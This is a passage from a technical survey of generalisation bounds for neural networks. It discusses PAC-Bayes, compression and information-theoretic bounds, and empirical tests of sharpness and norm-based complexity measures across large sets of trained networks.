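The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie above or below the true error. It does not cover one-sided bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

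PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided, and the theorem does not cover those for a randomised network. It does limit how small they can be once they are converted into bounds for the trained network without noise. Nagarajan and Kolter examined the two standard conversions. If the margin absorbs the noise, as in the PAC-Bayes proof of the spectral-norm bound, the bound in the linear example is again close to 1. If one instead adds the change in loss that the noise causes, the theorem only shows that the bound is at least about 0.22, which is not vacuous but is far above the true gap.

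Nagarajan and Kolter's argument about uniform convergence also applies to two-sided bounds that take a different value for each network. Li and Xu present their bounds as a departure from uniform convergence because each network has its own complexity, but that alone does not exempt them from the argument.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) replies that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier and separately bound the difference between the two. In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, which therefore has a good uniform-convergence bound. It disagrees with the original on only about 0.003% of new inputs. This makes the method work in the example, but bounding the difference requires knowing how the two classifiers behave on new data.

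### Optimising a PAC-Bayes bound

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples by making the bound itself the training objective:

1. Train a network on MNIST with SGD as usual.
2. Take a Gaussian posterior with its own mean and variance for every weight, starting from the SGD solution. Centre the prior on the random initial weights, with one variance λ for all of them.
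3. Minimise the noisy network's training loss plus a penalty of about √(KL/(2m)), drawing new noise at each of 200,000 steps. This adjusts the means, the variances and λ.
4. Round λ to a value on a grid fixed in advance, estimate the noisy network's training error from 150,000 random draws, and compute the bound.

Centring the prior on the initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and random initialisation determines which unit takes which role.

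The last step uses a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, KL(q‖p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1), where q is the noisy network's training error, p is its true error, and KL(q‖p) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The bound on the true error is the largest p that satisfies this inequality, which is found numerically. For the smallest single-layer network, q is 2.8% and the right-hand side is about 0.094, including a small term for choosing λ. The resulting bound is 16.1%, whereas the usual square-root form gives about 24%.

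| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, SGD | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
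| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

Random labels raised the divergence 39-fold and made the bound vacuous, as they should. However, widening two hidden layers from 300 to 1,200 units each raised the bound from 17.0% to 22.3%, though test error stayed at 1.5%. The bound is therefore informative, but it does not explain why extra width doesn't increase test error.

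The guarantee applies to the noisy network, whose test error is about twice that of the SGD solution. With true labels, the SGD solution stayed well within the region that the noise covers, which is good evidence that SGD had found a large region of low training error. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD has to end up in such regions.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a later PAC-Bayes bound by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues of about 2.3% on MNIST, for a noisy network with a test error of about 1.4%. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from fitting the prior to part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. For example, Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 60–70% of their CIFAR-10 training data before adding noise to its weights. The divergence was then only 1.62 nats, and the bound was 14.04% for a test error of 11.33%. Such a small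 divergence means that nearly all the learning happened before the bound applied, so the bound is close to an ordinary held-out test of the prior.

### Compression bounds

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) made the strongest claim for tightness in the title of their paper, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They train a network only within a random low-dimensional subspace of its weights, round the coordinates to a few values, and encode the result with a code that gives frequent values shorter codewords. If the description takes K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error is at most

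training error + √( (K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

for n training examples. This extends the earlier counting argument to networks that make some training errors. With 5,000 bits, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 19 percentage points.

Göring and colleagues quote bounds from this method of 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 99%.

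Zhang and Louis split such a bound into its two terms, training error and KL divergence, and found that neither behaves as an explanation of generalisation should. The compressed network's training error was large, and it rose with the size of the training set until it nearly matched the test error. The bound was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network fitted its training data about as badly as new data. The original networks, whose generalisation needs explaining, fitted their training data almost perfectly. The KL divergence, which measures complexity, hardly changed with the number of training examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

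The second finding is less damaging than the first, because a complexity term that stays flat as data accumulate is what we should eventually see if the real pattern has a finite description. However, the flatness is not evidence of such a pattern, because the experimenter chooses the dimension of the subspace, which largely determines the code length.

Bazinet and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied a later version of the method to a ResNet-18 already trained on half of their CIFAR-10 training data. Even after an extensive search over settings, the lowest bound came from a description of about 30 bytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all. That bound, 20.15%, was due mostly to the earlier training, which the description length does not include.

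### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) introduced conditional mutual information (CMI), which avoids the infinite values that Xu and Raginsky's bound can take. One draws n pairs of examples and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The CMI is the information that the trained weights contain about the coin tosses for someone who can see all the pairs. For a loss between 0 and 1,

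|average gap| ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

Each coin toss has an entropy of ln 2 nats, so the CMI is at most n ln 2 and the bound never exceeds 1.18. If the CMI is 0.01 nats per pair, the bound is 14 percentage points.

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example comes close to the maximum. The product w₂·x₂ has a magnitude of about 32 for a training example and about 1 for its partner, so the weights reveal every toss. Hellström and Durisi (2022) developed bounds that replace the information in the weights with the information in the losses on the pairs. In the linear example, the classifier gets both members of almost every pair right, so the losses reveal almost nothing about the tosses and the bound is close to zero.

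According to Bazinet and colleagues, CMI bounds tend to be non-vacuous for networks trained with SGD. However, they need labelled examples outside the training set, which could be used to measure the error directly. Suppose a network has no training errors and a held-out error of 1%. The classification losses on a pair reveal which member was used for training only if the network gets the held-out member wrong, so each pair provides about 0.01 · ln 2 nats of information, and the bound is about 12 percentage points. The information is low here because the held-out error is low, so the low information is a poor explanation of that error. Bazinet and colleagues add that the guarantees hold only on average, or only for the held-out half of the pairs.

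Information bounds can also fail on problems much simpler than deep learning. When the loss is convex with a limited slope and the weights are confined to a bounded region, gradient descent can come within about 1/√n of the best possible error. Peng and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 by Haghifam, Livni, Attias and their co-authors, which shows that for some of these problems the standard information bounds stay above a fixed constant however large n is. On some of them, any sufficiently accurate algorithm has to retain a lot of information about its training set, so low information in the weights is not necessary for good generalisation.

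Peng and colleagues restore the 1/√n rate with the same hypothetical perturbations that they use for SGD. Even if an accurate algorithm memorises a lot, its output is close to that of a hypothetical algorithm that memorises little. This second algorithm may use information about the data source that no real algorithm has.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data source. They prove that in the over-parametrised setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight. This result covers the norm and margin bounds.

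The same training set and trained network can come from two data distributions, one where the network is always right and one where it does no better than guessing outside the training set. With two labels, the true errors are about 0% and 50%, but a bound computed only from the training set and the network has the same value in both cases. If that value is high enough to be valid for the second distribution, it is at least about 50 percentage points too high for the first.

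Their other result concerns bounds that also take the training algorithm into account. No such bound can be uniformly tight for an algorithm that is accurate on certain families of data sources. An algorithm that does well on some sources must favour certain functions, and this preference causes errors on other sources.

These theorems don't rule out a bound that is tight for SGD on photographs, but such a bound would have to rely on an assumption about photographs or on further data about them.

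### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, tightened PAC-Bayes bounds without further data by removing the looseness that rescaling causes. The divergence between distributions of functions would be ideal for this because it is never larger than the divergence between distributions of weights, but nobody can calculate it for real networks. Rouchouse and colleagues instead searched for the rescaling of the hidden units that minimises the divergence between weight distributions. For Gaussian priors centred on zero, they proved that there is a single best rescaling and that adjusting one unit at a time finds it.

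For the two-weight network at (10, 0.1), the divergence is about 5,000 nats when the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Rescaling the weights and their noise together lowers it to 140 nats without changing the noisy network's training error. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rescaling typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

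Bazinet and colleagues turned the idea of a simpler surrogate into a method that works for any network. They train a surrogate that has a good bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the original network on unlabelled images. The original network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, with an allowance for sampling error.

Göring and colleagues bound a network's error using its own last hidden layer. They train on four fifths of the training data and classify each held-out image by a vote among the training images with the most similar last-hidden-layer outputs. Three measurements together bound the error of the network trained on all the data: the error of this vote, its disagreement with the network trained on four fifths of the data, and the disagreement between that network and the final one on new inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these were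 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. After allowances for sampling error, the bound was 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

The table compares bounds for image classifiers. Apart from the compression bound, they all apply to the original network without noise or rounding.

| Bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | 3.14 × 10⁸% | 3.80 × 10²¹% |
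| Compressed network, Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Representation quality, ResNet-18 | 2.6% | 13.0% |

The tightest bounds come from held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues get a tight bound for the surrogate trained on a random subset because they test it on the examples left out of that subset, so the bound does not depend on the surrogate's complexity. In Göring and colleagues' method, counting the partly trained network's errors on the held-out fifth would usually give a tighter bound than adding the vote's error and its disagreement with that network.

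Göring and colleagues' bound is useful mainly for its separate parts, which suggest a testable cause. They trained six-layer networks on SVHN with a penalty that pushes apart the hidden-layer outputs of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the hidden layers. It is still unclear why SGD normally groups images by class.

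They also give a reason why bounds based on noisy weights are loose. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a ResNet-18's weights reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, but the vote based on its last hidden layer was still 84% accurate, so much of the sensitivity to noise was in the final linear layer.

### Language models

Bazinet and colleagues also applied their method to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they had trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each surrogate kept the pretrained weights fixed and added a small trainable part that compressed to about 2 kilobytes. The description length excludes the pretrained weights because they do not depend on the reviews.

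The loss in this experiment could not exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. The bound for GPT-2 is non-vacuous, but it rules out only losses between 0.152 and 0.18. The surrogate for GPT-2 had a much higher test loss than GPT-2 itself, which accounts for part of the difference. For both models, the bounds on classification error were below the 50% expected from guessing. These bounds apply to classifying reviews, not to generating text.

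The method gives tighter results for the difference between two models. When Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits, the best version of each model had a classification error at most about 2 percentage points above the original's. Both versions were still too large for a non-vacuous compression bound on the error itself.

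## Tests across large sets of trained networks

Neyshabur and colleagues compared their measures with test error on small sets of networks. Later studies trained hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings and counted how often the network with the lower complexity measure also had the smaller generalisation gap.

### Ranking pairs of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. Their basic score for each measure was Kendall's rank correlation, τ, between the measure and the generalisation gap. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for an unrelated measure.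 A measure that orders 70% of the pairs correctly has τ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

A measure can reach a fairly good τ without containing any information about what happened in training. If the deeper networks in a collection tend to generalise better, a measure that depends only on depth orders most pairs of different depths correctly. Jiang and colleagues calculated that such a measure, with ties between networks of equal depth broken at random, would have a τ of 0.362 on their networks.

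To guard against this kind of confounding, they also varied one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the batch size) at a time. They computed τ within each group of networks that differed only in that hyperparameter, and averaged over the groups. They did this for seven hyperparameters and averaged the seven results. The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 on this average, because it helps with only one of the seven hyperparameters.

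Even this does not establish causation. A higher learning rate might reduce both the gap and a weight norm without the norm affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test based on mutual information. It compares pairs of networks for which up to two hyperparameters are already known, and calculates how much knowing which network has the higher measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. The score, from 0 to 1, is the lowest value over all choices of which hyperparameters are known.

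### Why a good regulariser need not be a good explanation

Another way to test a measure is to penalise it during training and see whether the networks generalise better. Jiang and colleagues argue that if they don't, this proves little, because the penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, or SGD may already keep the measure low without the penalty.

A regulariser's success is also ambiguous evidence that the measure it penalises explains generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, point out that weight decay often improves test performance, although rescaling can change the squared norm of the weights without changing the function. A regulariser only has to improve training in a particular setting, but for a measure to explain generalisation, low values must go with good generalisation across many trained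 networks.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method by Foret and colleagues, minimises the highest training loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy, but this does not by itself show that flat minima generalise better, because Wen and colleagues showed that SAM can succeed in cases where flatness cannot be the reason.

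Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, measured the sharpness of the minima that SAM finds. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, using the same ten random starting points and the same data order in both cases. SAM raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%. It also tripled the Fisher–Rao norm and roughly doubled a second measure of sharpness, both of which are rescaling-invariant. The Fisher–Rao norm is based on how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow in proportion. On TinyImageNet, a harder data set, SAM again raised accuracy but slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm.

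Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, reached the opposite conclusion about SAM with a different measure. They moved the weights in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could move before the training loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1, and estimated the volume of the low-loss region from these distances. SAM found larger minima by this measure, and its networks were also more accurate. The two results need not conflict, because whether SAM finds flatter minima depends partly on how far from the minimum one measures flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the loss at or very close to the minimum, while Fan and colleagues measured how far the low-loss region extends.

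### Results for more than 40 measures

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment five times, and once on SVHN.

They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. If they had used a fixed number of passes through the data instead, some networks would have fitted the training set more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They did not use data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because it often kept networks from reaching this loss.

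The table gives CIFAR-10 results for selected measures. For comparison, the last row uses the true generalisation gap as the measure, after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled average |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
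| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Weight norm with expected sharpness | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Weight norm with worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| True gap with noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral-norm measure, which resembles the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked networks worse than chance for all seven hyperparameters. Deeper networks generalised better but had much higher values of the measure, which gave a τ of −0.908 for depth. More dropout reduced the generalisation gap but increased several norms. Among the norms in the table, only the path norm had a positive correlation for every hyperparameter.

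The two combined measures correspond to the proposal by Neyshabur and colleagues to consider flatness and norm together. Each divides the norm of the weights by the size of the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%. One uses random perturbations and the other uses worst-case ones. Their scores of 0.360 and 0.398 mean that they order about 68% and 70% of the controlled pairs correctly.

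Leaving out the norm hardly changed the scores, which were 0.346 and 0.406 without it. This is some evidence against the claim that flatness must be combined with the norm to explain generalisation, but these networks may be a weak test of it. The norm corrects for differences in the overall scale of the weights, and stopping every network at about the same cross-entropy loss limits how much their scale can differ.

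The best measure in the table scales the worst-case perturbation to the size of each weight, much as Keskar and colleagues did. It beat the noisy version of the true gap on the controlled average. On the mutual-information test it scored 0.054, compared with 0.050 for the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points and about 0.022 for each combined measure. The spectral-norm measure scored 0.036 on this test despite its poor ranking, because a measure that is consistently wrong still provides information about the gap.

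All the networks were fairly small convolutional image classifiers, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not reflect models in production.

### Judging a measure by its worst case

A measure's average score can hide complete failures on individual settings. The combined measure with worst-case sharpness, for example, scored 0.816 for depth but −0.359 for dropout. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory should be judged by where it performs worst, so a measure should predict well under every change of settings that the theory is meant to cover.

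They still used each measure to rank pairs of networks, but scored it by its maximum error rather than its average. They divided the experiments into environments, each defined by a particular change of settings, such as doubling the width at a given depth and learning rate. The sign error in an environment is the share of pairs in which the measure and the generalisation gap change in opposite directions, and the robust sign error is the highest sign error across all environments. If a measure is right for 95% of the pairs in nine environments and for none in a tenth, its average accuracy is 85.5%, but its robust sign error is 100%.

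Dziugaite and colleagues evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN and varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. None of the measures had a lower robust sign error than a coin flip. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of settings.

With so many environments, the maximum is a severe criterion, because one bad environment outweighs any number of good ones. Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as a starting point and then look at each hyperparameter separately:

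- Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set.
- No measure reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some based on PAC-Bayes bounds did so in a large share of environments.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

The last result contrasts with the strongly negative scores that Jiang and colleagues found for the spectral-norm measure and the distance from initialisation when they varied the learning rate. How well a norm-based measure performs therefore depends on the norm and on the collection of networks.

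Dziugaite and colleagues do not require a measure to predict error under every possible intervention, since a measure can be a useful predictor within the range of normal training and fail outside it. They give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that fits the training data with a margin of at least 1 using the shortest possible weight vector. A bound proportional to the length of that vector can predict the classifier's error well. But multiplying the trained vector by 10 makes the bound ten times larger without changing any predictions, so the length does not cause the low error. The length is a by-product of the data and the training method, because widely separated classes allow a short vector and are also easy to classify.

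### Rescaling-invariant sharpness in modern networks

The early studies used small networks, and many of their sharpness measures changed when the weights were rescaled. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, removed both limitations. They used adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest increase in training loss that can result from changing each weight by at most a fraction ρ of its size.

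The two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows why rescaling no longer matters. With ρ = 0.1, each weight can change by up to 10%, so the product w₁w₂ can range from 0.81 to 1.21. The highest loss in that range is 0.21² ≈ 0.044, whether the weights start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hypothesis. The strong one is that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation, which would suggest a causal link. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalise well, though some sharp networks may too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which made their test more favourable to both hypotheses than those in earlier studies.

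They examined 56 vision transformers, which are networks that split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The networks were trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and other regularisation. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested CLIP (a network trained on images and their captions) and the language model BERT after further training on specific tasks. Across the experiments, sharpness was generally more closely related to settings such as the learning rate than to generalisation. A higher learning rate went with better generalisation in some experiments and worse in others. In several cases, sharper networks had lower errors on data from a different source than the training set.

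Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation across labels. This did not restore a reliable correlation with generalisation. Their main results for vision transformers used a radius of 0.002, which let each weight change by at most 0.2%, but they also tried other radii.

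### Sharper minima that generalise better

Two studies from 2025 looked for cases where sharpness and good generalisation occur together. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, and varied the gap between the circles. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but both invariant measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness can therefore reflect how precisely a network has to place the boundary between classes, even if the network has not memorised anything.

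Their larger experiments gave similar results. Data augmentation raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 88.6%, and the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.032 to 3.94. However, the reported gaps between training and test accuracy imply a training accuracy of about 99% with augmentation and 100% without it. Cross-entropy becomes almost flat once the correct label scores far above the others, so the networks that fitted the training images most completely would look flat by this measure for that reason alone. The comparison shows the flattest networks need not generalise best, but part of the difference in sharpness probably comes from how far training went.

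Regularisation also changed the relationship between sharpness and the gap. Flatter minima had smaller gaps among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that pooling different architectures can reverse a trend that holds within each one, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

Fan and colleagues trained one network on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, then measured the volume of the low-loss region around each minimum, using only the loss on the 60 digits. The network trained on 60 digits had the larger region but generalised far worse. In a typical run, test accuracy was 67.5% with 60 digits and 97.7% with the full set. The flattest solution that fits a given training set is therefore not necessarily the one that generalises best.

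This is not evidence that training should aim for sharp minima. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images instead of correctly labelled ones, the minima also became smaller, but the networks generalised poorly. When they varied only the batch size on a fixed training set, networks in larger minima had higher test accuracy. Their explanation is that most sharp minima generalise badly and a few generalise very well, while training on a small set almost always finds a large minimum. More data removes the large minima that generalise poorly.

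A more direct counterexample comes from a single training run, in which the data, architecture and starting point are all the same. Networks that learn arithmetic on remainders can fit their training examples long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes barely changed the training loss but greatly increased test accuracy. The volume of the low-loss region shrank steadily throughout, so the minimum became sharper as generalisation improved. Fan and colleagues did not see this large reduction in volume on MNIST.

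### Measures that change when the error does not

Zhang and Louis tested measures in the opposite way, by looking for small changes in training that leave a network's error almost unchanged. They call a measure fragile if such a change greatly alters its value or reverses its trend.

In one experiment, ResNet-50 networks were trained on growing subsets of FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at the same learning rate, the path norm was close to 0.1 and both rose and fell. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and dropped by four orders of magnitude as they grew. The test error changed little between these settings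 despite the large differences in path norm, and dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove this mismatch.

The same change in Adam's learning rate reversed the path norm's response to wrong labels. The path norm also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%, falling slowly with SGD and rising with Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam then continues to increase the scale of the outputs, while SGD restrains it. Although the path norm was among the better-performing measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues, its value depends heavily on the optimiser.

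In networks whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights, two training runs can provably compute the same function at every step while their weights differ by orders of magnitude. One run uses a fixed learning rate and weight decay, and the other uses an exponentially growing learning rate with a matching schedule of weight decay. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then gives different values for identical predictions.

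The combined measure with expected sharpness, which had scored 0.360, was less sensitive to training settings but failed to distinguish between data sets. Its values were nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with both SGD and Adam, even though the networks' error was much higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and fell more slowly with additional data. Jiang and colleagues could not have detected this failure because they ranked networks only within each data set.

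A measure can be insensitive to training settings and still be uninformative. Zhang and Louis also calculated how much each measure varies among networks with nearly the same test error, and the parameter count was among the most stable. It is stable because it depends on neither training nor the data, which is also why it cannot explain generalisation.

### A bound based on functions

As an alternative, Zhang and Louis use a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the functions an architecture tends to produce, and not on the trained weights. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. Statisticians call this probability the marginal likelihood. The bound follows from the PAC-Bayes theorem in three steps:

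1. Take the distribution of random weights as the prior.
2. Take the same distribution, restricted to weights that fit the training set, as the posterior. It is 1/p times as dense as the prior wherever it is not zero, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p).
3. Since every network in the posterior has zero training error, the sharper form of the theorem that Dziugaite and Roy used gives −ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1), where m is the number of training examples and the error is the average over the posterior.

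With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/p) = 1,000 nats, the bound on the error is 9.6%. For random labels with two classes, ln(1/p) is on average at least 10,000 · ln 2 ≈ 6,931 nats, because the probabilities of all 2^10,000 labellings cannot add up to more than 1. The bound is then at least about 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The bound therefore responds to the difficulty of the data, unlike the other PAC-Bayes measure.

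In experiments on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound ranked the data sets correctly, stayed close to the measured errors, and fell at about the right rate as data was added. It also rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels.

The bound is this stable because it leaves out the training process. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Zhang and Louis estimate it with a Gaussian process, a model that approximates a very wide network. The estimate cannot show how an optimiser affects generalisation or how a network learns useful features from data. It also describes a random network that fits the training set rather than the one SGD found.

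Zhang and Louis accept these limits and present the bound as a reference for calibrating other measures. They recommend running the same stress tests where feature learning matters. If the bound stopped tracking the error there but a measure of the trained weights tracked it, that would be evidence for that measure.

They also agree with the objection that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, since different optimisers can find different functions, but say that a measure should not change dramatically when the predictions and test error stay nearly the same. Another objection is that newer measures already correct for scale. They reply that margin-normalised and similarly corrected versions still reversed their trends in some of the tests.

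### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

The combined measures might score low because of the formula that merges two quantities into one number. Cheng and colleagues therefore kept sharpness and complexity separate. They assumed only that a network lower than another on both should also have the smaller gap. They made no prediction for a network that is lower on one and higher on the other.

A pair of networks for which there is a prediction is a candidate pair. The contradiction rate is the share of candidate pairs in which the prediction is wrong. Consider four networks:

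| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

Five of the six pairs are candidates, since there is no prediction for B versus C. A has a smaller gap than each of the other three, as predicted. B and C are also predicted to have smaller gaps than D, but both have larger ones. The contradiction rate is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40%. A measure unrelated to the gap would give about 50%.

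Cheng and colleagues combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The sharpness measures all scale perturbations to the size of each weight. Two describe the curvature exactly at the minimum, and two use perturbations over a larger radius. Of the latter two, the averaged measure adds random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. One of the complexity measures is the function norm, the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of images after subtracting each image's average score. It depends only on outputs, so it is the same for any two sets of weights that compute the same function.

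They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum for each architecture, and kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. The table gives contradiction rates for the averaged sharpness measure, at the minimum and over the larger radius. The first two rows and the last row are for CIFAR-10, and the others are for CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Weight norm, at minimum | Weight norm, larger radius | Function norm, at minimum | Function norm, larger radius |
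|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The radius often mattered far more than the choice between average and worst-case sharpness. Ranking the vision transformers only by curvature at the minimum put 85% of all pairs in the wrong order, while using the larger radius reduced this to 27%. This suggests that the poor results of Andriushchenko and colleagues may be partly due to the small radius in their main comparison, although the two studies used different data and training.

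Weight norm explained generalisation well within most single architectures, but not when Cheng and colleagues pooled 152 networks of four kinds. Function norm worked in both cases. Neither norm explained generalisation in WideResNets without batch normalisation, where the contradiction rate stayed near 31% with function norm and the larger radius. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this case needs better measurements or a third factor.

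The rates are low partly because the method leaves out some pairs. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, function norm alone ordered 16.2% of all pairs wrongly and larger-radius sharpness alone 19.1%, while the two together had a contradiction rate of 1.5%. These figures imply that the two measures agreed on the order of only about two thirds of the pairs, so the method made no prediction for the remaining third. The measures do complement each other, because they rarely make the same mistake. But the 1.5% rate covers only the easier pairs, so it is not comparable with the scores of 0.360 and 0.398, which cover all the controlled pairs.

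### Does the size of the outputs predict the gap by construction?

Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues use the difference in error rates. This choice matters for function norm because larger outputs can increase the test loss without causing more errors.

Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and on every image its output for one label exceeds its output for the other by 5. It classifies all the training images and 90% of the test images correctly. The training loss is 0.007 and the test loss is 0.507, so the gap in loss is 0.50. Doubling all the outputs changes no prediction, so the gap in error stays at 10 percentage points. But the loss on each mistake rises from about 5 to about 10, so the gap in loss doubles to 1.00. The function norm also doubles. Among networks with similar error rates, function norm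 therefore predicts the gap in loss partly because both grow with the scale of the outputs.

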